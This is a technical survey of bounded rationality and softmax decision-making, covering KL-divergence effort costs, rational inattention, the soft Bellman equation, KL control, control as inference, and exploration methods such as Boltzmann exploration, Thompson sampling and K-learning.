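With about 200 draws, the agent comes within 0.01 of the best policy. A hard maximiser would have to evaluate all one million policies to be sure of finding the best one. The acceptance probability is an average over the default, so it depends on the share of policies with each value, not on how many policies there are. With a billion policies and the same spread of values, the agent would still need about 19 draws at β = 10.

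### How close to the best?

An older and simpler model of bounded rationality is ε-optimality, in which the agent is content with any action whose expected value is within ε of the best. Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, connect the two models. Always taking the best action a* would cost log(1/π₀(a*)) nats. The soft maximiser's free energy must be at least as high as that of this policy, and its expected value is at least as high as its free energy. Its average loss is therefore at most

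ε = (1/β) log(1/π₀(a*)).

With a uniform default over M options, the loss is at most (log M)/β, a bound that Geist and colleagues also prove. A default that favours the best action lowers this bound. For example, if the default takes the best action 10% of the time, the loss is at most 2.3/β, however many other actions there are.

The bound can be very loose. For the million policies at β = 10, it allows a loss of 1.38, which is more than the difference between the best and worst policies, while the actual loss is 0.11. It also limits only the average loss. Braun and Ortega state as a corollary that any decision is within ε of the best once β is large enough, but their proof doesn't establish this. A softmax agent still occasionally takes options far below the best, which an ε-optimal agent never does.

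### Other measures of effort

Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, start from weaker assumptions about cost. They define an elementary computation as moving a little probability from a less likely option to one that is at least as likely. This reverses the transfer from a richer person to a poorer one that economists use to define a reduction in inequality. If the default isn't uniform, options are compared by how likely they are relative to their default probabilities. Deliberation is a series of these steps, and any function that rises with every step counts as a cost.

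Many functions qualify as measures of decision effort, including KL divergence and the Tsallis family used to derive sparsemax. Gottwald and Braun prove that KL divergence is the only continuous one for which the effort of successive stages always adds up to the effort of the whole decision. Under a large class of other measures, the agent can save effort by splitting a decision into stages. They suggest that KL divergence may therefore measure the part of the effort that no better strategy can remove, though they leave open when this holds.

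They also prove that raising a softmax agent's β raises its effort under every cost function of this kind, so we can read a higher β as more deliberation without accepting KL divergence as the measure of effort. The exact choice probabilities still depend on the measure. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) replaces KL divergence with other members of a broad family, the f-divergences, and each produces a different trade-off.

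KL divergence also ignores how similar two actions are. Suppose a driver's default is to turn the wheel by exactly 10 degrees. Always turning it by 11 degrees and always turning it by 90 degrees both have infinite KL divergence from that default. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) makes this objection and proposes limiting the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the agent has to shift probability between actions.

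### Rational inattention

In the theory so far, the default is fixed before the agent deliberates. In rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, the agent chooses the default. The agent doesn't know the state of the world and is penalised for learning about it. The penalty is the mutual information between the state and the action, which is the average KL divergence between the agent's choice probabilities in each state and its overall choice probabilities. The penalty is zero if the agent has the same choice probabilities in every state.

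In 2015, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out what this implies for choices between discrete options. In each state the agent follows a softmax whose reference policy is its own average behaviour. This reference policy gives the lowest average divergence, because for any reference policy q, the average divergence equals the mutual information plus the KL divergence of the agent's average behaviour from q, and the second term is zero only when q equals that average behaviour. Gottwald and Braun compute the solution by repeatedly finding the softmax for the current reference policy and then replacing that policy with the average of the resulting choices. *On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) restates the problem as minimising average free energy, with the weight on mutual information as the temperature.

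Optimising the default changes the predictions. Suppose a commuter can take a bridge or a tunnel, the quicker route is worth 1 and the other 0, and β = 1. The bridge is quicker on 60% of mornings. With a fixed uniform default, the commuter takes the quicker route 73% of the time, whichever it is. With the optimised default, the commuter takes the bridge 87% of the time when it is quicker, but the tunnel only 52% of the time when it is quicker. The commuter still takes the quicker route 73% of the time overall, and the information used per choice falls from 0.11 to 0.09 nats.

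If the bridge is quicker on more than 73% of mornings, the commuter always takes it and stops checking the traffic. With a fixed default that includes both routes, softmax would still give the tunnel a nonzero probability.

Rational inattention also handles the red and blue buses better. Suppose a commuter has to find out each morning whether the car or the bus is better, and a second bus appears that is always just as good as the first. The commuter can keep the same total probability of taking a bus and pick the colour at random, which gives the same value for the same information. The new bus therefore doesn't lower the probability of taking the car.

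The agent needs to know how often each state occurs, which is a lot to ask of a limited thinker. Gottwald and Braun also study an agent that has to learn these frequencies from examples. They find that its best default comes from Bayesian inference, which itself often requires extensive computation.

### Information and computation

The main objection to the theory is that KL divergence measures information rather than the number of steps thinking takes. Consider a million policies, of which one is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. At β = 10, the rejection sampler needs about 21,600 draws on average and still returns a worthless policy 98% of the time. Any blind search of that length would do about as badly. But the KL divergence is only 0.19 nats, about a tenth of that in the earlier example, where the agent needed 19 draws.

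The two measures come apart because of how the logarithm of the expected number of draws divides:

log(expected draws) = KL divergence + β × (U* − expected value).

For the single good policy, almost all of the 9.98 total comes from the second term, which is treated as lost value rather than effort in the free energy.

An agent that needs to limit its draws can also do better than softmax. In the example with values of x², suppose the agent accepts any policy worth at least 0.897. It needs 18.9 draws on average, the same as the softmax agent at β = 10, but its mean value is 0.948 instead of 0.893. This rule has a higher KL divergence, 2.94 nats. A softmax agent with the same divergence would reach a mean value of 0.962, but rejection sampling would need about 52 draws. Softmax therefore gives the highest mean value for a given KL divergence, but a fixed threshold gives a higher mean value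 for the same average number of draws. If each draw reduces the agent's payoff by the same amount and the agent knows how values are distributed, a fixed threshold is the best stopping rule, a standard result in the economics of search.

Many hard problems don't look like a search among options. Deciding whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a choice between two answers, so starting from even odds, it reduces uncertainty by at most 0.69 nats, whether it takes a second or a year. Gottwald and Braun give the milder example of finding an item in a list, which takes far fewer steps if the list is sorted, even though the reduction in uncertainty is the same.

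Ortega and Braun leave to future work how their model relates to time and memory, the usual measures of computational cost. One alternative is to measure effort directly. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) divides the cost an AI agent incurs on a task by the minimum the task requires. A ratio of five means the agent used five times the necessary effort.

Gottwald and Braun reply that the relation between uncertainty and resources depends on the process, and that the information-theoretic theory gives a baseline when we know nothing about that process. This seems right to me, but it means giving up the claim that 1/β measures the trade-off between utility and thinking in general.

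### Metareasoning and interruption

Metareasoning explicitly accounts for the computation that thinking requires. The agent estimates the benefit of further thought and the computation it would take, and stops when the benefit no longer justifies the computation. Ortega and colleagues object that this replaces one optimisation problem with another that is usually harder. The agent maximises a plan's value minus a penalty for the computation used to evaluate the plan, but working out that penalty also takes computation. Accounting for this extra computation creates a third problem, and so on without end.

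Braun and Ortega instead propose that the agent looks for the best option until it is interrupted by running out of resources, at a moment it can't foresee. An outside observer can then describe its choices as a trade-off between value and the resources used, although the agent never calculated one. They compare this to the "as if" models of economics, in which people behave as if they were optimising.

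Interruption does produce soft choices, but they aren't generally softmax in value. Ortega and Braun analyse an agent that draws m options at random and keeps the best. If values are continuous, the probability density of ending with a given value is proportional to its default density times F^(m−1), where F is the share of options with lower values. This is a softmax with β = m − 1 and log F in place of value. Only an option's rank matters, so making the best option a hundred times better wouldn't change how often the agent chooses it.

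They also prove that, as m grows, the difference between this agent's choices and a softmax with β = m shrinks exponentially. But both distributions concentrate on the best option as m grows, so they would converge even if they were very different at smaller m. The rejection sampler does choose by a softmax over value, but only because it applies β at every draw, and the theory doesn't explain how the agent got that number.

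The regress is also a smaller problem for metareasoning than it looks, because an agent can use a rough stopping rule without proving that it is the best one. In another example from Ortega and Braun, an agent draws from values between 1 and 10, with 0.02 deducted for each draw, and its expected net gain peaks at around 35 draws. A metareasoner could learn a number like that from experience and then apply it without further thought.

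### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed a different answer to the regress in 1995. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that performs best on average in its environment, among the programs its machine can run. The agent doesn't have to reason about its own limits, because the designer, or a process such as evolution, has already optimised the program. Time and memory enter the definition directly, since they determine which programs the machine can run.

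Bounded optimality gives little support to random choice. A randomised program's performance is an average over its random seeds, so a program that always uses the best seed does at least as well, provided the machine has room to store that seed. Randomness can help against an opponent. If the agent examines options in a fixed order, an opponent who knows the order can put the good ones last. Ortega and colleagues list protection against this as one advantage of random search.

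Gottwald and Braun see their approach as compatible with bounded optimality, because both restrict what the agent can do and then look for the best behaviour within the restriction. Theirs restricts the probabilities of an agent's responses to each situation, while bounded optimality restricts the programs, which requires a far more detailed description. They also fit a simple form of metareasoning into their theory. When an agent first chooses between decision problems, or between ways of deciding that take more or less computation, it should compare their free energies, which include a penalty for the thinking still to come.

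I think bounded optimality is the better definition of what a limited agent should do, but it predicts little until someone specifies the machine. Softmax makes predictions from a set of values, a default and one parameter. For an agent whose inner workings are unknown, softmax may be the only practical option.

### Systematic errors

Real limits often make an agent wrong in the same way every time. A chess program that searches three moves ahead may lose to the same four-move trap in every game. A softmax model with the correct values and a uniform default predicts that the program will sometimes avoid the trap, and will avoid it more often the worse the consequences are. But the program's error doesn't depend on the consequences, because its search doesn't reach them.

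The theory's defenders can attribute such errors to the default policy. If the program's default strongly favours the losing move, a small amount of deliberation won't overcome it. But the default explains an error only if we can measure it separately, for instance by observing what the agent does when it has no time to think. Otherwise the theory can fit any choice probabilities p that are all above zero, because for any values Q and any β, a default proportional to p(a) exp(−βQ(a)) reproduces p exactly. In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge the more general point that one can construct an objective for any policy.

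Some versions of the theory do predict systematic errors. The rationally inattentive commuter neglects the tunnel even when it is quicker. Braun and Ortega describe another bias, in an agent that has to estimate the value of each action by sampling its possible outcomes. If the agent applies the same kind of soft selection to outcomes, with a second inverse temperature β′, it values an action at roughly its average plus β′/2 times the variance of its outcomes. At β′ = 0.1, an action that yields 6 half of the time and 0 otherwise seems worth 3.44 instead of 3, so the agent tends to prefer it to a certain 3.4. (A negative β′ has the opposite effect and makes the agent cautious.)

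Soft choice explains other errors less well. Ortega and Braun concede that explaining the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of inconsistent choices between gambles, may require either letting β change with the context or adding a further bias in how people decide.

Even a good fit wouldn't show that the agent is saving effort. In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) compares information-theoretic bounded rationality with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep outcomes close to a preferred distribution, and finds that the two lead to the same behaviour in MDPs. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary the resources available for thinking, such as time, and check whether β changes as bounded rationality predicts while the values and the default stay the same.

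## How does soft choice work over a sequence of decisions?

In an MDP, the value of an action depends partly on the agent's later choices. A soft maximiser makes those choices by softmax too, so it has to account for this when it works out what an action is worth now.

### The soft Bellman equation

We can derive the equation by working backwards. At the last decision, the action values are just the rewards, so by the one-step result the agent's best total of expected reward and entropy bonus is their log-sum-exp. One decision earlier, each action brings a reward and leads to states whose best totals we now know. Adding these gives the value of each action, and the agent again faces a one-step problem. Repeating the argument gives, for every state,

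Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), and V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s,a)).

The agent takes action a in state s with probability exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). It still averages over the next states, because it doesn't choose which one occurs.

Suppose an agent can stop and collect 2.6, or continue without reward to the earlier state, whose actions are worth 3, 2 and 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and β = 1. That state has a soft value of 3.35, so continuing is worth 0.9 × 3.35 = 3.01. The agent therefore continues with probability 0.60, and the soft value of its starting state is log(exp(2.6) + exp(3.01)) = 3.52.

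A hard maximiser would also continue, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. But the soft agent takes the best of the three actions only 70% of the time, so continuing earns it 2.37 on average. On reward alone, it should stop. It usually continues anyway, because the entropy bonus it expects in the next state counts towards the value of going there.

### How much reward softness loses

If the agent can return to the same state, there may be no last decision to start from. We can instead guess the state values, put them into the right-hand side of the equation to get new values, and repeat. This is value iteration, and it works because of two properties of the log-sum-exp. It never falls when an action value rises, and adding a constant to every action value adds the same constant to the result. Therefore, if two sets of action values differ by at most d, their log-sum-exps also differ by at most d, which makes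 the log-sum-exp a non-expansion.

If two guesses at the state values differ by at most d, discounting shrinks the gap to at most γd, and neither averaging over next states nor taking the log-sum-exp can widen it. Each round of value iteration therefore multiplies the gap by at most γ, which makes it a contraction. It follows that the equation has exactly one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

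For example, suppose a single state has two actions that both lead back to it. Working gives a reward of 1 and resting gives 0, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The equation becomes V = 0.9V + log(e + 1), so V = 13.13. Starting from a guess of 0, value iteration gives 1.31, then 2.50, and the remaining error falls by 10% each round. The agent works 73% of the time, so 7.31 of V is discounted reward and the other 5.82 is entropy bonus. Always working would give a discounted reward of 10, which is 2.69 more than the soft policy gets.

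The one-step limit on lost value, (log n)/β for n actions, extends to sequences. The soft policy's reward can fall short by no more than its entropy bonus, which now adds up over the whole future:

lost return ≤ log(number of actions) / (β(1 − γ)).

In the example, the limit is 6.93. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it ten times larger, so an agent that plans further ahead needs a proportionally higher β for the same guarantee.

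Pitis also proves that the true return, the discounted reward without the bonus, never falls as β rises. Suppose the best policy at a high β earned less reward than the best policy at a low β. The high-β policy would then need more entropy to make up the difference. But entropy has more weight at the low β, so the high-β policy would also beat the low-β policy there, which contradicts the low-β policy being the best at that β. An agent that knows the transitions and has the right rewards therefore can't increase its true return by lowering β.

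### The pull towards states with many actions

The entropy bonus affects where an agent goes as well as how randomly it acts. A state with n worthless actions has a soft value of (log n)/β. With ten such actions, this is 2.30/β, so a soft planner prefers the state to a sure reward of 1 whenever β is below 2.30. At β = 1, it chooses that state 79% of the time.

The agent collects the bonus again at every step. If the ten actions lead back to the same state and γ = 0.9, the soft value rises to 23/β. The repeated bonus can make an agent prefer not to finish its task. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it finishes, and it can wander in four directions. At β = 1, wandering brings a bonus of 1.39 per step, which exceeds the penalty, so the robot values wandering above finishing.

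A reference policy removes this pull. With a default π₀(a|s) in each state, the soft value becomes

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(β Q(s,a)).

*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) derives this version from a limit on deliberation and proves that value iteration still converges. In this version, a state is never worth more than its best action, so a state with ten worthless actions is worth 0. In the stop-or-continue example, a uniform default makes continuing worth only 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.03, and the agent stops 64% of the time.

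An entropy bonus and a uniform default still give the same policy if every state has the same number of actions and the process never ends.

A penalty for departing from the default introduces the opposite bias, because the agent now plans to reach states where its default already does well. Suppose a state has one action worth 3 and 999 worth 0, and β = 1. The state's soft value is 6.93 with an entropy bonus and 0.02 with a uniform default. A default that takes the good action half the time raises the value to 2.36.

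### KL control

Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, found a class of problems in which the soft Bellman equation becomes linear. The agent has no separate actions. If it does nothing, state s leads to state s′ with probability p(s′|s), which we can call the passive dynamics. The agent may replace these probabilities with any others, as long as impossible transitions stay impossible, and it pays a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence from the passive dynamics. This is KL control. The passive dynamics act as the reference policy, so without discounting

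V(s) = r(s) + (1/β) log Σ p(s′|s) exp(β V(s′)).

Writing z(s) = exp(β V(s)) and taking exponentials of both sides turns this into

z(s) = exp(β r(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).

The equation is linear, with no maximum or logarithm, so standard methods can solve it. The agent's best probability of moving from s to s′ is then proportional to p(s′|s) z(s′).

Suppose a walker is in a corridor with two rooms, A and B, between a left exit next to A and a right exit next to B. Each step from a room costs 1, the right exit pays 3, and the left exit pays nothing. By default the walker drifts left or right with equal probability. At β = 1, the exits have z = 1 and z = exp(3) = 20.09, and the rooms satisfy

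z(A) = 0.184 (1 + z(B)), and z(B) = 0.184 (z(A) + 20.09),

where 0.184 is half of exp(−1). The solution is z(A) = 0.894 and z(B) = 3.859. The walker moves right from room A with probability 3.859/4.859 = 0.79, and from room B with probability 0.96.

Linearity also makes it easy to replan when the goal changes. For any payoffs at the exits, z(A) = 0.190 z(left) + 0.035 z(right), where the two weights depend only on the passive dynamics and the cost of a step. If the prize moves to the left exit, the walker can reuse the same weights.

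*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) proposes that the brain plans in this way, using a stored map of where a default policy leads. Piray and Daw tested the method on a tree of choices seven levels deep, with two branches at each point and random costs from 0 to 10. With a uniform default, the method came close to the lowest possible cost. The model also predicts that choices will be biased towards the default, which they connect with habits and slips of action.

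Todorov used the equation to approximate problems that have no KL penalty. If each step has a large cost, dividing a state's total cost by the cost per step gives roughly the length of the shortest path to the goal. On a small grid, a cost of 50 per step gave every length exactly after rounding down. He also converted an ordinary grid problem, with separate actions and random costs, into the linear form. The approximate values closely matched the true ones (R² = 0.986), although he had no theoretical guarantee of this.

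The equation is linear only without discounting. With a discount factor γ, z(s′) becomes z(s′) to the power γ, though Todorov observed that repeated substitution still converged quickly. A more serious limit is that the agent must be able to set the probabilities of the next states directly, whereas a driver, for example, can choose a road but not the probability that it is icy.

If we substitute the linear equation into itself repeatedly, z(s) becomes the average of exp(β × total reward) over trajectories that follow the passive dynamics. In 2005, Kappen developed a related linear theory for systems that move continuously under random disturbances, known as path-integral control because the average runs over whole paths. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extends the approach from KL divergence to the Rényi divergences, a family that includes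 KL divergence.

### Control as inference

Averages of exponentiated rewards also appear when we treat planning as a question about probabilities. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets up the question as follows, here with β written explicitly:

1. The agent picks actions at random from a uniform default.
2. Each step counts as a success with probability exp(β r(s,a)). Rewards must not be positive for this to be a probability, but we can subtract the largest reward from all of them.
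3. Given that every step was a success, we ask which actions the agent probably took.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to its original probability times exp(β × total reward). *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) traces this approach to Todorov's later work on control. If the outcome of every action is certain, the answer to the question in step 3 is exactly the soft Bellman policy.

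It is different when outcomes depend on chance. Learning that the agent succeeded tells us something about its actions, but also that it was probably lucky. The action values become

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(β V(s′)),

which applies a soft maximum to the outcomes where the soft Bellman equation takes their average.

Suppose β = 1 and the agent can choose between a sure 4 and a lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The ticket is worth 0.1 on average, but the formula gives it a value of log(0.01 exp(10) + 0.99) = 5.40, so the agent takes it 80% of the time. Among successful ticket holders, 99.6% hold a winning ticket, and the agent plans as if this were its own chance of winning. If losing meant a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the ticket's value would fall only to 5.39. In general, a chance p of winning a prize is valued at no less than the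 prize minus log(1/p)/β, so a one-in-a-million chance lowers the value by at most 13.8/β.

Levine explains that such an agent in effect assumes it can influence chance, subject to a penalty. In Todorov's problems the agent can influence chance, so the formula is correct there. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, separate the two cases by giving every point in a decision tree its own inverse temperature. An infinite value represents an agent that maximises, zero represents pure chance, and minus infinity represents an opponent who picks the worst outcome for the agent. Plain conditioning on success uses the agent's own β at chance points, where the value should be zero. Grau-Moya and colleagues use a similar second parameter for the agent's doubts about its model of the world, so a designer can choose to make the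 agent optimistic or pessimistic.

Levine fixes this by considering only trajectory distributions q that keep the true transition probabilities, and choosing the one with the smallest KL divergence KL(q‖c), where c is the distribution conditioned on success. This is variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. The true transition probabilities appear in both q and c, so they cancel. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising expected reward plus 1/β times entropy over all the steps, which leads back to the soft Bellman equation. The ticket is then worth 0.1, and the agent takes it 2% of the time.

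Restricting the transitions gives the right behaviour, but it weakens the case that soft choice follows from the laws of probability. Bayes' rule alone produces an agent that gambles. The restriction is an extra assumption, and so is the exponential link between reward and success. Levine's approach is more valuable as a source of algorithms, because methods for approximate inference carry over to planning and learning. Soft actor-critic, a widely used method for training agents, optimises the same objective, as do some methods for inferring rewards from behaviour.

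### Averages without a bonus

Some learning algorithms choose actions by softmax but leave out the entropy bonus. They value a state by the average of its action values, weighted by the softmax probabilities. Counting only reward seems more sensible, but the weighted average is not a non-expansion, so it can change by more than any of the action values do. If β = 1 and two actions are worth 3 and 0, raising the better value by 0.1 raises the average by 0.109, because the agent also takes that action more often.

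As a result, the agent's values can have several consistent solutions. Suppose it can play a round of a game for a reward of 0.2 or quit for nothing, with γ = 0.98 and β = 1. The value of playing must satisfy

Q = 0.2 + 0.98 × Q × (probability of playing),

and that probability itself depends on Q. The solutions are 0.52, 2.99 and 9.98. An agent that expects to keep playing values a round at 9.98 and almost never quits. An agent that expects to quit soon values it at 0.52 and quits 37% of the time. Either expectation confirms itself. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution here, with playing worth 10.00.

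Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed was the first published MDP with two such solutions. It has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.98. They tested it with SARSA, a learning algorithm that updates its estimates using the actions the agent actually takes. At β = 16.55, the estimates kept moving back and forth between the two solutions. The problem seems uncommon in practice. Planning with the weighted average failed to finish within 1,000 rounds on 8 of 200 randomly generated MDPs, and 3 of the 200 had more than one solution.

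Asadi and Littman proposed replacing the weighted average with mellowmax, the soft value with a uniform default. For n values x, it is

mm(x) = (1/ω) log((1/n) Σ exp(ω xᵢ)).

The parameter ω plays the role of β. Mellowmax approaches the plain average as ω goes to zero and the maximum as ω goes to infinity. It differs from the log-sum-exp only by a constant, so it is a non-expansion for the same reason. Planning with mellowmax finished in all 200 random MDPs and took an average of 201 rounds, compared with 232 for the weighted average.

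Mellowmax has the same bias as a uniform default. In the game, it gives playing a value of 0.44 at ω = 1. An agent that always played would incur a divergence penalty of log 2 = 0.69 in every round for a reward of 0.2.

Asadi and Littman pair mellowmax with a softmax policy whose β varies from state to state so that the average action value equals the mellowmax value. In the three-action state at ω = 1, the matching β is about 0.45. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) notes that finding this β takes a numerical search in each state. The same paper reports that, as the inverse temperature rises, the weighted average approaches the maximum faster, while mellowmax does more to reduce the overestimates from maximising over noisy values. *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (2020) adds a second parameter that gives more weight to higher values, and setting it to zero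 recovers mellowmax.

### Discount factors above one

The soft Bellman equation is guaranteed to have a solution only if the discount factors are below one. Pitis also considers discount factors that depend on the action and can exceed one, as they might for an investment that compounds. In his example, a single state has a safe action with a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky action with a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. A hard maximiser always takes the safe action and gets 20 in total. Taking the risky action once would give it −25 + 2 × 20 = 15.

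A soft maximiser always gives the risky action some probability, and each time it takes that action, everything afterwards counts double. For the soft Bellman equation to hold, V must satisfy

exp(β(10 − 0.5V)) + exp(β(V − 25)) = 1.

As V rises, the safe action's term on the left shrinks and the risky action's term grows. If β is below (1/5) log(27/4), or about 0.382, their sum stays above 1 for every V, so the equation has no solution. Value iteration then raises V without limit, although the best policy is worth only 20. Above this threshold, the equation has a stable solution near 20.

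Pitis resolves the problem by requiring that the distant future eventually stop mattering under every policy, a condition from his earlier work. He proves that the soft Bellman equation then has exactly one solution for every β above zero. But the condition rules out his own example, because an agent that always took the risky action would give later rewards ever more weight. If a task breaks the condition in the same way, the designer's only protection is to keep β high enough.

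## Does softness help an agent that is still learning?

Pitis's proof that softness never increases true return applies to an agent that knows its transitions and rewards. A learning agent has only estimates of them, so the proof doesn't rule out a benefit from randomness.

An agent that is still learning can be soft in two ways. In soft exploration, it acts randomly to gather information, but its goal is still the highest reward, so the randomness can fade as its estimates improve. Epsilon-greedy choice is an example. With a soft objective, the goal also includes an entropy bonus, so the agent stays random even when it has nothing left to learn.

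### Boltzmann exploration

Choosing by softmax over estimated values is called Boltzmann exploration. The simplest test for it is the multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state in which each action, or arm, gives a random reward with an unknown mean. Regret is how much less total reward the agent can expect than if it always chose the best arm. With the best algorithms, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

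*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) explains why Boltzmann exploration has trouble matching this. The agent must raise β over time, or it will keep taking worse arms at a constant rate. If two arms have means that differ by Δ, β would have to grow about as fast as (log t)/Δ, where t is the round number, even if the agent knew both means exactly. With a gap of 0.1 and the slower schedule β = 2 log t, the agent would still take the worse arm 6% of the time after a million rounds.

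If β rises quickly from the start, an early mistake can become permanent. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The agent tries each arm once, and B pays nothing, as it does 40% of the time. The agent estimates B's value at 0, and only another try can correct this. With β = 3 log t, it tries B in round t with a probability of about 1/t^1.5. These probabilities shrink so fast that the agent has a 29% chance of never trying B again and losing an average of 0.1 per round forever. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds under any schedule that keeps β above 2 log t from the start.

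The paper also gives a schedule that works, which holds β at 1 for an initial period and then raises it. Because β never falls in this schedule, the paper overstates its negative result when it describes it as a failure of all monotone schedules. The length of the initial period depends on the gap between the arms and the total number of rounds, which the agent usually doesn't know, so it is hard to know when to raise β.

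The underlying problem is that softmax ignores how uncertain each estimate is, as Poole and Mackworth point out. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues fix this using the equivalence between softmax and Gumbel noise. Their method, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, adds Gumbel noise to each arm's average reward, divides that noise by the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the arm, and picks the arm with the highest total. An arm tried once therefore gets ten times as much noise as an arm tried a hundred times. The choice probabilities no longer follow the softmax formula. For K arms and T rounds, regret is at most of order K(log T)²/Δ, and the agent doesn't need to know Δ or T.

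Their simulations ran for a million rounds, with one arm that paid out with probability 0.51 and nine that each paid out with probability 0.5. When the researchers set the best arm's rewards to zero for the first 5,000 rounds, all three standard versions of Boltzmann exploration failed to identify it. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration still performed well, as did an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which adds a bonus to the estimated rewards of rarely tried arms and chooses the arm with the highest total.

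*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) keeps the ordinary softmax rule but adds phases of pure exploration, which reduces the bound to order K(log T)^(1+α) for any α above zero. The negative result also applies only to softmax over plain averages. Many bandit algorithms instead divide each observed reward by the probability of the choice that produced it, so rewards from rare choices count for more. Some softmax rules that do this have good guarantees.

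### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a method that accounts for uncertainty directly. The agent keeps a probability distribution over how good each action is, draws one possibility from it, and takes the action that would be best if that possibility were true. It therefore takes each action with the probability that the action is best, given the evidence so far.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* compares the methods on a small problem. One action always gives a reward of 1, and many others give slightly less than 1. Another action has a fixed but unknown reward, equally likely to be 2 or −2, and trying it once reveals which.

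- **The best possible learner** tries the unknown action immediately. It loses 3 if the action is bad and nothing if it is good, so its average regret is 1.5.
- **Thompson sampling** tries the unknown action with probability one half in each round until it knows the answer. If the action is good, the agent waits one round on average and loses 1. If it is bad, the agent loses 3 once. The average regret is 2.
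- **Soft Q-learning**, which applies softmax to values from the soft Bellman equation, treats the unknown action as worth its average of 0. With 100 actions and β = 5, it tries the unknown action about once in 14,600 rounds.

Lowering β helps soft Q-learning, but even at zero the agent would try the unknown action only once in 100 rounds. Adding actions of known value slows learning further, even though they are irrelevant to what the agent needs to learn.

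K-learning largely solves this problem with a small change to the inference view from the previous section. The agent applies the soft maximum to its own uncertainty, valuing an action at (1/β) log of the average of exp(β × value) over everything it considers possible. At β = 5, the agent values the unknown action at 1.86 instead of 0, and under softmax it chooses that action 43% of the time. K-learning's average regret on this problem is at most 2.2.

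The same formula made the agent in the previous section overvalue lottery tickets. Here the optimism is useful, because the agent loses reward only once from a bad surprise but can benefit from a good one in every later round. In larger problems, K-learning gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience with that action.

Exploration is harder when a reward requires a long sequence of correct actions. In the DeepSea environment, an agent starts at the top left of a square grid and falls one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is at the bottom right, so the agent must move right every time to reach it. With 20 rows, random movement succeeds about once in a million attempts. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well as the grid grew, with tables of values and neural networks alike, but soft Q-learning did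 not.

Methods based on the inference view can still work very well when random behaviour finds rewards often enough, and they are easy to use with neural networks. Thompson sampling needs a distribution over possible environments, which can take a lot of computation. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) links both Thompson sampling and K-learning to the probability that an action is optimal given the data. The standard inference view replaces this probability with exponentiated rewards.

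### How entropy helps optimisation

Entropy can also speed up learning when the agent has nothing to discover. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy in small steps, each in the direction that most increases expected reward. They often give each action a number, called a logit, and use softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. Each step changes an action's logit in proportion to the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The logit of an action with a tiny probability therefore hardly changes, even if that action is the best.

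Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* with three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to the best one after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, it moved towards the action worth 0.9 and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. The algorithm used the exact gradient throughout, so missing information didn't cause the delay.

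They prove that without an entropy bonus, the shortfall in reward after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and that this rate can't be improved. Once a worse action's probability x is small, it falls at a rate proportional to x², so the last errors take a long time to disappear. With an entropy bonus, the shortfall shrinks exponentially, as exp(−Ct) for some positive C. Cutting a small shortfall to a tenth takes about ten times as many total steps without the bonus, but only a fixed number of extra steps with it.

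The two rates measure progress towards different targets. With a fixed bonus, the method converges to the softmax policy for that β, not to the best action. Mei and colleagues suggest two ways to remove this bias:

- **Turn the bonus off** once the best action has become the most probable. Their bound on the length of the first stage grows exponentially with β, and the second stage goes back to the 1/t rate.
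- **Raise β gradually** in proportion to log t. They have only partial results for this version, because its probabilities approach zero and the original proof no longer applies.

These results assume a separate logit for every action in every state. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves exponential convergence for continuous states and actions, provided a linear combination of chosen features can represent the soft action values, up to a constant in each state.

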